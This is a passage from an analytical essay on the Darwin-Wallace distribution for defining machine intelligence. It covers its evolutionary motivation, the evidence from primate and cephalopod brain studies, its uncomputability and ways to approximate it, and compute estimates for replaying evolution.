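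A model by the mathematician John Kingman shows the same difference between surviving and multiplying. As *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (2020) explains, a fixed proportion of the population in each generation consists of mutants whose fitness is drawn from an unchanging distribution, while the rest reproduce in proportion to their fitness. Kingman called this the "House of Cards" because a mutation destroys what evolution has built. The population settles into the same equilibrium whatever its initial state, and if selection is strong enough compared with mutation, a positive share of the population gathers at the highest fitness. Replacing the dead with draws from pA resembles Kingman's supply of mutants, but it lacks the reproduction that lets the fittest spread.

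Drawing replacements from the current population effectively reintroduces reproduction. No agent has a parent, but each newcomer is an exact copy of an existing agent, and more common agents are copied more often. The claim that the process has no reproduction or inheritance is fully accurate only when replacements come from pA.

*Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* (Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues) describes another version of the recursion, which tests a large set of programs against opponents from the current distribution and gives each program a new probability directly related to its score. The paper suggests that the starting distribution might then matter even less to the final result. This is plausible for programs in the set, because a rare program with a high score no longer has to build up its share over thousands of steps. But the set has to include a capable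 program first, and any set small enough to test can contain only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to simulate the Darwin-Wallace process. The calculation above treats shares as exact probabilities, so a type with a share of 2^-1000 can grow like any other. A simulated population of a million agents would have only about a 10^-295 chance of containing that type at the start, and if the type were absent, it could not be copied.

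Fixed rewards are also unrealistic in a social environment, where an agent's reward depends on who else is present. Suppose the adaptive type lives by exploiting simple agents, and its reward falls from 0.6 when it is rare to 0 when it makes up three quarters of the population. At that point the two types have equal death rates, so the adaptive share stops growing at 75%. With three types that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the shares might never settle. Drawing replacements from the current population therefore lets a rare capable type spread but does not guarantee that it takes over.

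Selection also does not favour complexity for its own sake. If a reflex agent and a sophisticated learner earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same at every degree. The learner becomes more likely than before, relative to the reflex agent, only if it earns more, so the base environments have to let agents affect one another.

### Could a reference machine do the same job?

In a footnote, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that some reference machine could make the ordinary universal distribution match a Darwin-Wallace distribution, at least approximately, if one ignores running time and leaves out some environments without agents. The evolutionary process may therefore seem unnecessary, since one could choose that machine and keep the weights of 2^-K.

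A theorem in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) supports the footnote's general idea. The theorem covers predictors that mix all hypotheses of a certain broad class, using positive, lower semicomputable weights. For every such mixture, some universal machine produces exactly the same predictions when it runs random bits as its program.

The proof constructs the machine from the weights. If a hypothesis has weight 3/8, the machine gives it one codeword of 2 bits and another of 3 bits, so random bits select it with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The weights add up to at most 1, so there are enough prefix-free codewords to do the same for every hypothesis. After reading a codeword, the machine runs the corresponding hypothesis.

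The Darwin-Wallace distribution doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it gives no weight to environments outside its multi-agent class. Mixing in a small amount of an ordinary universal prior would fix that. The theorem also requires that a program be able to approximate the Darwin-Wallace weights from below. The footnote does not establish this, and the distribution has several computability problems.

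Even if the machine exists, the construction is still needed, because assigning the codewords requires the weights, which the Darwin-Wallace process defines. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer any particular weighting, since it provides a machine for every mixture that meets its conditions.

An equivalence would still limit how far apart the two distributions can be. Suppose a program of 2,000 bits could approach the Darwin-Wallace weights from below on an ordinary machine. An environment with a Darwin-Wallace weight of one in a thousand would then need at most about 2,010 bits on that machine, 2,000 for the selection process and about ten to pick out the environment. This would hold even if the environment contained ten agents whose separate descriptions took 1,000 bits each. A description of simple physical laws can save bits in the same way when those laws produce complicated inhabitants.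 But the environment's ordinary weight could still be only about 10^-605, so it would count for almost nothing in the Legg-Hutter score and for a thousandth of the total in the Darwin-Wallace score.

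## What would an evolutionary distribution add, and does biology support it?

The Darwin-Wallace distribution can raise the weight of a social environment by hundreds of orders of magnitude. This is an improvement only if other agents belong at the centre of a definition of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think they do, and they argue from biology:

1. Intelligence evolved over millions of generations among other living beings.
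2. A definition of intelligence should favour the kind of environment in which intelligence evolved.
3. It should therefore measure agents among other agents of similar intelligence.

They state the premise and the conclusion but leave the step between them implicit. The word "similar" reflects coevolution. When predators get better at anticipating their prey, the prey that are hardest to anticipate survive, so an animal's opponents improve along with it.

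### What other agents would add

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues borrow two terms from the study of animal signals. Mind-reading means predicting another agent by modeling it, and manipulation means using such a model to influence that agent's behavior. Inborn routines, such as an anteater's way of dealing with ants, don't count as either.

A model of another agent is a short description of its behaviour, so finding patterns still matters, as it does under the universal distribution. But an opponent can change its pattern once someone has found it. Suppose one player hides a coin in the left or right hand and another guesses which. If the hider alternates, a guesser who notices is right every time. But if the hider has worked out the guesser's rule, the guesser is wrong every time and would do better to guess at random, which is right half the time.

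Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an extreme case, the elusive-model paradox. A predator tries to be where its prey will be while the prey tries to avoid it, so the better predictor has the advantage. But if each could model any computable behaviour, each would have to predict a rival that was also predicting it, and the calculation might never end.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect cooperation in social environments to favour agents that can settle on one explanation. An agent can quickly tell others a single short theory, but not a weighted mixture of theories like AIXI's.

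Other agents also make environments harder. An agent that has found the shortest way through a fixed maze can't improve, but in a contest, rewards get harder to earn as the opponents get better. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect this to continue far beyond human intelligence. The distribution's difficulty isn't capped at the human level, but many of its simple base environments probably have low limits. In noughts and crosses, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so a cleverer opponent doesn't make the game any harder.

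### Children and apes on the same tests

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite an experiment to support the biological premise. One of them, María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda, also co-authored the paper that reported it, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). The experiment gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children should have led by a similar margin on all kinds of tasks if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on social tasks if humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another.

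| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

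The averages fit the second prediction, but they depend heavily on two tasks. Removing the stick task, which had only one trial, turns the tie on physical tasks into a lead of about 5 points for the children over the chimpanzees. Removing the copying task cuts the children's lead on social tasks from 38 points to 20. Guessing could also succeed in 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which raises low scores on the physical tasks and narrows the gaps there. The children's advantage is still larger on social tasks, but the contrast is weaker than in the averages.

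Herrmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that humans are better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children beat both ape species at physical tasks that involved judging a cause before acting, such as working out which cup rattles.

The social tasks also may not measure what their names suggest. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. Apes have larger brains, but they did no better than the monkeys on any of the three groups of social tasks. The macaques followed a person's gaze in 57% of trials, more often than the children had. Following a gaze can be a simple reflex, so Schmitt and colleagues don't conclude that macaques understand minds better. They also warn that the tasks may underrate other primates because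 they were meant to reveal specifically human skills.

This experiment is also difficult to use in support of a definition of general intelligence, because Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the children's advantage came from specialised social skills rather than greater general intelligence. They argued that these skills later help children learn the rest of what their culture knows. A test made up mostly of social environments might therefore measure a human speciality. It would reveal broader ability only if agents had something worth learning from one another, and most Darwin-Wallace base environments are so simple that agents would have little to pass on.

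### Group life or food?

Biologists study why intelligence evolved by comparing many species, usually with brain size as a proxy for intelligence, because an experiment on living children and apes can't show the cause. According to the social brain hypothesis, which the psychologist Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s, the demands of group life favoured larger brains. The main rival explanation is that the demands of finding food favoured them.

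In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) used a much larger sample of primates than earlier studies had. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. DeCasien writes in an essay about the study, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, that the project began with conflicting findings. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous species and another in species where several males and several females mate with one another, yet researchers in both cases claimed that their results supported the social brain hypothesis.

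The link with fruit has more than one explanation. Fruit is scattered in space and time and often has to be extracted from a skin, so getting it may take intelligence. It also supplies more energy than leaves, and brains use a lot of energy. *Whatever you want* (2019), a study of why results in this field are inconsistent, also lists the reverse explanation, that brains may have grown for some other reason and then required a richer diet.

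Later work again supports a role for sociality. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) used a model in which brains adapt slowly, so a species' past way of life can still affect its brain today. Across 128 species, diet and social factors together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Species with more complex social systems tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eating species tended to have smaller ones. But group size, a common measure of social complexity, had a slightly negative effect. Doubling it would shrink the brain by 2.7% over the 73 million years of the primate family tree.

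The studies conflict partly because they use different measures of brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality was consistently linked to the absolute size of the brain and neocortex (the brain's outer layer), while diet was linked to brain size relative to body size.

The newest defence of the social explanation gives diet a secondary role. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, compared up to 31 pairs of primate species. Differences in brain size, adjusted for body size, correlated with differences in group size (0.61) and fruit-eating (0.42). Dunbar argues that predators make large groups worthwhile, large groups require large brains, and fruit provides the energy for those brains. On this view, two studies that found no link with group size had tested what limits brain growth rather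 than what drives it. The distinction is reasonable, but correlations among so few pairs can't establish which change came first, and Grabowski and colleagues found no positive effect of group size in a larger sample.

Evidence from other animals is also mixed. *Why big brains?* (2021) links brain size to both ecology and some measures of sociality in primates, but mainly to ecology in carnivores. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, combined studies of many species and found that more social animals tend to perform better on cognitive tests or have larger brains. Most of those studies were of mammals and birds.

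Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a useful contrast, because many are solitary, short-lived and even cannibalistic. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species. Those that live on or near the seafloor, which is generally richer in food than open water, had larger brains. This effect was about two thirds as large as that of body size. Sociable species had, if anything, somewhat smaller brains than solitary ones. Basava and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, but their data make it hard to argue that large brains require group life.

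Brain size is an uncertain measure of cognitive ability. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) points out that both the social and the ecological theory assume whole-brain volume reflects cognitive ability. Behavioural tests avoid this assumption. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) describes a comparison of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, in which species with more varied diets did better and group size made no difference.

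Biology therefore doesn't support the claim that social life was the main cause of intelligence, though it was probably one cause in primates. The argument for the Darwin-Wallace distribution needs only the weaker premise that intelligence evolved among other agents, including predators, prey and rivals as well as companions. Even a solitary octopus has to catch prey and avoid fish. But nearly all animals, including the anteater and the horseshoe crab, evolved among other agents, so the weaker premise can't explain why only some became intelligent.

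Agents in the Darwin-Wallace distribution have identical bodies and equal standing, so they resemble members of one species more than predators and prey. The base environments are also mostly simple. If scattered fruit or a complicated seafloor helped produce intelligence, the distribution leaves out much of what made natural environments demanding.

### From origin to definition

Even if intelligence had evolved only because of social life, it wouldn't have to mean social ability. A trait can acquire new uses, and those may be what we want to measure. Human hands got much of their structure from ancestors who climbed trees, but we don't judge a surgeon's dexterity by how well the surgeon climbs. DeCasien suggests that the human brain may instead have been selected first for technological innovation and acquired social uses later.

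The evolutionary argument needs a separate reason to care about past environments. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a better argument for including other agents, based on the future. They take the growth of multi-agent systems, in which several programs compete or work together, as a sign that intelligent machines will not work alone. If so, a test should include other agents because the machines will meet them. This would hold even if intelligence had evolved in isolation, but it only justifies giving other agents as much weight as they will have in the machines' work.

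Choosing opponents of similar ability also has a practical advantage, because close games reveal more about a player's strength. A strong chess player beats every beginner and loses every game to the best programs, so we learn little from those results about how strong the player is. This advantage comes from how measurement works and doesn't depend on evolution either.

### Survival without intelligence

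A distribution based on selection might also reward traits other than intelligence. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grant, cockroaches and some bacteria thrive even though the individuals adapt poorly. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes further and questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, eat a broad diet, and shelter in burrows or water. Humans have, in a very short time, developed several ways to destroy themselves, such as nuclear weapons.

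Some of this evidence is weak. The horseshoe crab figure covers a group of related genera, while the human figure covers only one species in a primate family tree that goes back 73 million years. Intelligence is missing from the lists of traits that helped animals survive mass extinctions, but that may only mean that few researchers have tested it. Klotz also accepts that 300,000 years is too short a record to judge human intelligence by, and that intelligence could be valuable for reasons other than survival.

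Large brains can help an individual animal but endanger its species. Klotz cites one study in which birds with relatively large brains were less likely to die, and another in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction. Large brains lengthen pregnancy, delay weaning and reduce litter size.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues answer the objection that success isn't intelligence by pointing out that their agents have identical bodies, are selected as individuals, and face abrupt changes of environment. The first two features largely answer the cockroach example, since neither a hard shell nor its species' rapid breeding can save an agent that earns little reward. Theَ third is a weaker defence, because a simple routine may work in many environments. Klotz mentions the philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between "transparent" environments, where simple responses to signals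 are enough, and "translucent" ones, where an animal must keep track of hidden facts. Replacing one transparent environment with another need not favour intelligence, so the defence depends on the other agents making the environment harder to interpret.

These replies also weaken the appeal to biology. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, whereas a Darwin-Wallace agent needs no energy to think unless the designer adds that requirement. Selection is more likely to favour intelligence among agents that have no bodies, do not breed and need no energy. But this differs from the process that produced intelligence on Earth, so the history of life on Earth is weaker evidence of what it would produce.

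The objection is also weaker against an intelligence score than against a theory of evolution. The definition tests an agent among the survivors, but doesn't declare every survivor intelligent. If the survivors turned out to be dull, the test would be easy, but cockroaches wouldn't get a high score just for surviving.

### A score relative to its company

When an agent interacts with others, its reward depends on who the others are. Suppose 100 players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of the others, everyone chooses 0. But if the others choose at random, the average is about 50, so a player who reasons only one step ahead and chooses 33 wins, while a player who chooses 0 loses.

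Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that a highly intelligent agent could score below a less intelligent one at a low degree, meaning after few steps of selection. They reply that testers can reintroduce the stronger agent at a higher degree, where it could rank correctly. In the number game, the stronger agent might recover even at a low degree, because after a few rounds an agent that models its opponents would notice that they choose at random and would switch to 33. The distribution is meant to reward this ability, so some apparent reversals would disappear if agents had time to learn.

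Other problems would remain. When agents beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the best one depends on which opponents are most common, and a higher degree does not necessarily settle which is best. Scores from different degrees are also hard to compare. An average reward of 0.2 among very capable agents may be more impressive than 0.9 among weak ones, but the definition gives no way to convert between them.

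The Darwin-Wallace score depends on the choice of reference machine, as the Legg-Hutter score does, and on several other settings. This is a drawback, but it does not make the score unusable, because every agent faces the same distribution of opponents once all the settings are fixed.

### Problems with nobody else in them

Proving a theorem or finding a way out of a forest takes intelligence even if nobody else is involved, but such abilities would count for little under a distribution that puts nearly all its weight on social environments. In the results of Herrmann and colleagues, the children and chimpanzees tie at 68% on physical tasks, while the children score about twice as high on social tasks. The weights given to the two kinds of task therefore determine whether the children appear about twice as capable as the chimpanzees or no more capable.

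The loss would be small if social and solitary ability usually went together, and there is some evidence that they do. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues suggest that when animals can learn from others, selection also improves their ability to learn alone. But two species can differ in many ways besides sociability, and large-brained, solitary octopuses suggest that problem-solving can evolve without social life.

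A definition could ensure that solitary ability counts by mixing populations of one with larger ones. Someone would still have to choose the proportions, and the studies of brain size don't provide them. Those studies estimate how strongly diet and group life are associated with brain size, which doesn't determine how much each kind of task should count.

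## Why can such a distribution not be computed?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the Darwin-Wallace distribution "uncomputable in so many ways" that testers need a practical alternative, but they don't prove that it is uncomputable. Part of the claim follows in a few lines from known theorems, because the distribution's definition includes Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. Most of the other obstacles disappear if every program has a time limit, but the calculation would still take far too long on any real computer.

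### Complexity can be approached from one side only

Suppose a program could compute K for every string. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. This second program might be a few thousand bits long. Since it prints the string, the string's K is at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. So no program can compute K.

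The weight 2^-K is still lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approach it from below. It does this by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time. If a 100-bit program prints the object, the object's weight is at least 2^-100. If a 60-bit program prints it a thousand years later, the estimate rises about a trillionfold. The estimate never falls, and it eventually reaches the true weight, but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the object.

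The Darwin-Wallace distribution is uncomputable at every degree. If the same population of agents is placed in two base environments, μ and μ', the agents' weights cancel out, and the ratio of the two Darwin-Wallace weights is 2^(K(μ') − K(μ)). A program that computed these weights could therefore compute the difference in complexity between any two base environments and, given the complexity of one, the complexity of all the others. That is impossible if, for example, every string has a base environment that displays it forever.

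This proof uses only the weight of the base environment, which selection leaves unchanged, so it does not show that selection adds any uncomputability.

### Agents that never answer

An agent drawn at random from all programs may compute forever without choosing an action. Nobody can reliably screen out such agents, because no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

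Environments drawn from the universal distribution can get stuck too, but each stuck program affects only one environment. In a Darwin-Wallace population, one stuck agent stops all the others, because the base environment needs an action from every agent before it can respond. If a tenth of all programs get stuck, only 35% of ten-agent populations start without a stuck agent. After 100 replacements, only about one population in 100,000 is still running. The 2011 definition does not specify what happens when an agent gets stuck.

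A time limit solves this. An agent that has not answered after, say, a million steps could take a default action such as staying still. Every program is then a working agent, although some capable programs that run slowly will play badly.

### Conditions that no program can check

The definition requires base environments to treat all agents alike. An environment could run an unrelated program in the background, treat all agents equally until that program stops, and then give agent 1 a bonus. This environment meets the requirement only if the program never stops. An algorithm that could check every environment for equal treatment could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

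The remedy is to enforce the condition instead of checking it. If an environment randomly assigns the agents to their places before the first step, they all face the same chances.

An environment is social if one agent's behaviour can affect another's reward. This condition is undecidable for the same reason, because the background program could switch the interaction on. A tester could require the effect to appear within a fixed number of steps. With two agents, four actions each and ten steps, there are 16^10 action sequences to try, or about a trillion. The check is finite, but repeating it for every environment would take a lot of computation.

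### Averaging over infinitely many histories

The probability q_i(π) that agent π holds a given place after i steps is an average over all starting populations, environments and sequences of events. There are infinitely many of these, and whether an agent survives depends on rewards, which in turn depend on what every other program does.

The infinity is less of an obstacle than it looks. The probability of one history is a product of starting weights, the chances of each action and observation, and the chances of dying or surviving. None of these factors is negative, and a program can either calculate each one or approach it from below. By adding up more and more histories, the program also approaches the total from below. If we treat each program as a separate agent and accept some lost weight, q_i is therefore lower semicomputable, like the universal distribution. This result supplies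 a condition missing from the footnote where Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some reference machine could reproduce their distribution.

The weights 2^-K add up to less than 1, and the missing weight distorts selection. If the agents' weights add up to 0.3, for example, each replacement multiplies the total probability of the histories that contain it by 0.3, so populations with many deaths lose more weight than populations with few. Dividing by the sum of the agents' weights would correct this, but that sum can only be approximated from below. As its estimate rises, the quotient can fall, so estimates of the corrected probabilities can move in either direction.

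A quantity is limit computable if a program's estimates converge to it, even if we can never tell how close they are. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists Solomonoff's prior as lower semicomputable and its normalised version as limit computable but not lower semicomputable. The normalised Darwin-Wallace weights are probably also limit computable but not lower semicomputable, although this would need its own proof.

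The whole distribution becomes computable if programs are drawn by tossing coins in a language where the tosses are certain to complete a valid program, and if every program has a time limit for each response. The first change makes the weights add up to exactly 1. With both changes, a computer could work out the weights at any degree to any accuracy, given enough time.

### Agents that predict each other

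*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces the history of the elusive-model paradox, in which predator and prey each try to predict the other. Michael Scriven first used it to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable, and Lewis and Richardson refuted his argument. Dowe and Solomonoff each rediscovered the paradox later, and Dowe connected it to the halting problem.

Brand and Dowe study it as a repeated game of matching pennies between two programs, a pursuer and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1. The pursuer wins if the choices are equal, and the evader wins if they differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if each player simulates the other to predict its choice, they loop forever. If both programs do stop, at least one has predicted wrongly, since the choices cannot be both equal and different.

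Brand and Dowe prove that the game has no equilibrium if both players must use programs that always stop. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change. Suppose the evader picks its program at random, with a 99% chance of picking one from a list of 1,000. The pursuer can copy the first program on the list and move on to the next after each loss. If the evader's program is on the list, the pursuer loses at most 1,000 rounds and wins all the rest. The evader can use the same method against any pursuer by doing the opposite of what the listed program does. So either player can beat any fixed strategy of the other.

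The result changes if programs may run forever and giving no answer counts as a 0. The pursuer can then work through all possible programs, because if the program it copies never answers, neither does the pursuer, and both choices count as 0. To escape, the evader would have to answer 1 exactly when the copied program never stops, which it cannot compute. The pursuer therefore loses only finitely many rounds against any evader. This advantage depends on counting a missing answer as a 0, and the Darwin-Wallace definition does not specify whether to do so.

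Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the shortest program for such a sequence is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program for the predictor. He also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits.

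So every agent in a Darwin-Wallace population has a possible opponent that can evade it and is hardly more complex. If such opponents appear and spread, the population may never settle on a best type. But this does not make the distribution uncomputable at a given degree. With time limits, two agents that simulate each other both run out of time and take their default actions, and the process continues.

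### The ideal learner falls outside its own class

A related problem concerns the best possible agent. A learner that updates a prior will learn to predict its opponents if the prior gives their strategies positive probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best response of a learner that believes its opponents' strategies come from that set.

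Small sets with this property exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The set contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". A learner who expects such opponents does best with a strategy of the same form. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property because the best response is no longer in the set.

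AIXI has this problem too, since it lies outside the set of environments it considers. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is not even limit computable, although a version whose expected reward comes within any chosen margin of the best is limit computable.

Limiting the computation does not help. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length that take at most t steps per turn. Running all of them takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains the predictor takes more than t steps too. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. Likewise, an agent that models its rivals by running them has to leave out rivals as slow as itself.

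One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. Suppose a program makes this query about itself and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would be wrong. The oracle instead answers at random with equal odds, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither answer is then an error, because the probability is neither above nor below one half. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable but none is computable.

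*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to build a set that contains every computable strategy and the ideal learners' best responses. In a repeated game with known rules, these learners eventually play almost as in an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, learners that care mostly about the next reward end up choosing each side about half the time. Learners that don't know the rules need to explore more, which they can do by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, according to how likely they think it is, and acting on it for a while.

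Earlier theorems seemed to rule out any such set. Wyeth and colleagues explain that those theorems apply only if every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the set that always picks an action the randomised one might well take. Their set does not meet this condition. Their construction also requires all players to consult the same oracle, which they find hard to justify in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

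*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they treat themselves as part of the world. This matters when an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Classical game theory recommends defecting, but an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects both to choose the same action, so it cooperates.

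These results give a consistent account of ideal agents that reason about one another, which AIXI does not provide. They do not make a Darwin-Wallace distribution easier to compute, because its population consists of whatever programs survive, and few of those will resemble ideal learners. A best response to that population exists even without these results, because a fixed distribution of opponents is a mixture of environments that a perfect planner could use as its prior.

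### Charging programs for their running time

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention two computable replacements for K but concede that the distribution would still be intractable. One is Levin's Kt, under which a 100-bit program that runs for about a million (2^20) steps scores 100 + 20 = 120.

Kt is computable because the search for the best program is finite. A program that prints a 1,000-bit string is a little over 1,000 bits long, so the string's Kt is not much higher than 1,000. To find the exact value, it is enough to run each program of length l for roughly 2^(1000 − l) steps, since a slower program could not give a lower value. This takes about 2^1000 steps in total, or 10^301.

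A much faster method is unlikely. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) draws on a 2006 theorem about how hard Kt is to compute. It implies that if Kt were quick to compute, every problem solvable in exponential time would have solutions that are quick to check, which few computer scientists expect.

The second replacement is Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives slow programs less weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares it with a variant based directly on Kt. Both are priors over strings, so they would need adapting to environments that respond to actions.

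| Prior | Weight of a program of l bits that takes t steps | Time to compute the prior for a string of n bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solomonoff's prior | 2^-l | Not computable |
| Variant based on Kt | 2^-l / t | At most doubly exponential in n, but not polynomial |
| Speed Prior | 2^-2l / t, up to a constant factor | At most exponential in n, but not polynomial |

Doubly exponential growth is so fast that 2^(2^n) exceeds 10^301 when n is only 10. But Filan and colleagues find that if some program generates the string quickly, the Speed Prior takes only polynomial time to compute, and the Kt variant takes exponential time.

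Even if these weights were free, they would replace only the starting weights pE and pA. The selection process would still have to run.

### Drawing samples

A tester can draw an environment without knowing its weight. Tossing coins produces each program with the right probability, and a time limit discards those that get stuck. Even the Kt variant is easy to sample. The tester draws a program by coin tosses, then draws a time budget that has a 1/t chance of being at least t steps. A program of l bits that needs t steps finishes with probability 2^-l / t, which equals its weight. If budgets are capped at a million steps, the average budget is only about 14 steps.

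However, quick sampling may exclude the slow programs that might produce complicated agents from simple laws. Filan and colleagues show that, in the Kt variant, all strings that take more than t steps to produce have a combined probability of at most 1/t. If the same held for environments, a world that needed 10^30 steps to evolve its inhabitants would in practice never be sampled.

A Darwin-Wallace sample of degree i also requires the history of selection. If replacements come from the original distribution, computing that history takes little work, but selection has little effect. For example, ten agents over 1,000 steps require 10,000 agent decisions.

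The version in which success compounds is much harder to sample exactly. Replacements come from q, which averages over all possible histories. The obvious way to draw a replacement is to simulate a separate population up to the step where it is needed, but agents die in that population too, and replacing them requires simulating further populations. With ten agents that each have a 1% chance of dying per step, the expected number of decisions grows by about 10% per step, reaching about 1.4 million after 100 steps and 10^43 after 1,000.

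A tester can avoid this growth by running one large population and copying its current members. A million agents over 1,000 steps need only a billion decisions. But this only approximates the distribution, and it will almost certainly miss the rare capable types that selection is supposed to make common.

### How much computation did evolution use?

*How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) estimates how much computation it would take to replay natural evolution by simulating 10^25 neurons over a billion years. Finishing within one year would take a computer capable of an estimated 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) puts the total at about 10^41 operations.

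The largest AI training runs that researchers had estimated by 2025 used somewhat less than 10^27 operations. Even if today's largest runs use 10^28, Cotra's figure is ten trillion times higher.

These estimates are only a rough guide to the Darwin-Wallace process, and they could be too high or too low. Natural selection acted mostly on bodies, disease resistance and reproduction, so a process that selects only for reward might need far less computation. But both estimates mainly count the activity of nervous systems and leave out the physical world. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution on Earth may have been unusually lucky, since anyone making such an estimate must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are.

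The largest difference is the lack of mutation, so a Darwin-Wallace agent has to be drawn complete. Even if each draw took a single operation, 10^41 draws would be enough to find a particular program of at most about 136 bits, the length of 17 characters of text. With 10^28 draws, the limit is about 93 bits. The process could find longer agents only if a large enough share of longer programs were capable, and nobody knows how large that share is. Without mutation, the process could therefore require far more computation than natural evolution.

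### Nobody can say how many steps are enough

A tester would also have to choose the degree, and the 2011 paper gives no rule for choosing it. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) proves that in general no algorithm can predict when an evolving system will become adapted. In the paper, a system counts as adapted if a short program can recover a description of the environment from the system's current state.

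The proof uses a system that simulates an arbitrary program. The system's state contains nothing useful about the environment until the program stops, when it comes to contain a full description. The system adapts at that moment, so predicting when it adapts would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can therefore make this prediction in general, even given all the rules and the starting state.

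Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also study open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps growing without large drops. They use complexity measures under which random strings are simple, such as the length of the part of a description that captures an object's regularities. They prove that if an algorithm can identify the times when a system is adapted, this complexity cannot keep growing steadily at those times. Open-ended evolution of this kind therefore requires adaptation that no algorithm can predict.

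Their theorems concern deterministic systems that run forever, while a Darwin-Wallace distribution involves chance and stops after i steps. The theorems still make it unlikely that a general method could work out, from the settings alone, the degree at which capable agents become common, though they do not show that any particular degree is uncomputable. Running the process and looking at the survivors would not reliably reveal that degree either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that artificial-life simulations tend to stagnate at some point. If a population has produced only simple agents after a million steps, a tester cannot be sure whether it has stagnated or needs more time.

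## What happened when agents took tests built on these distributions?

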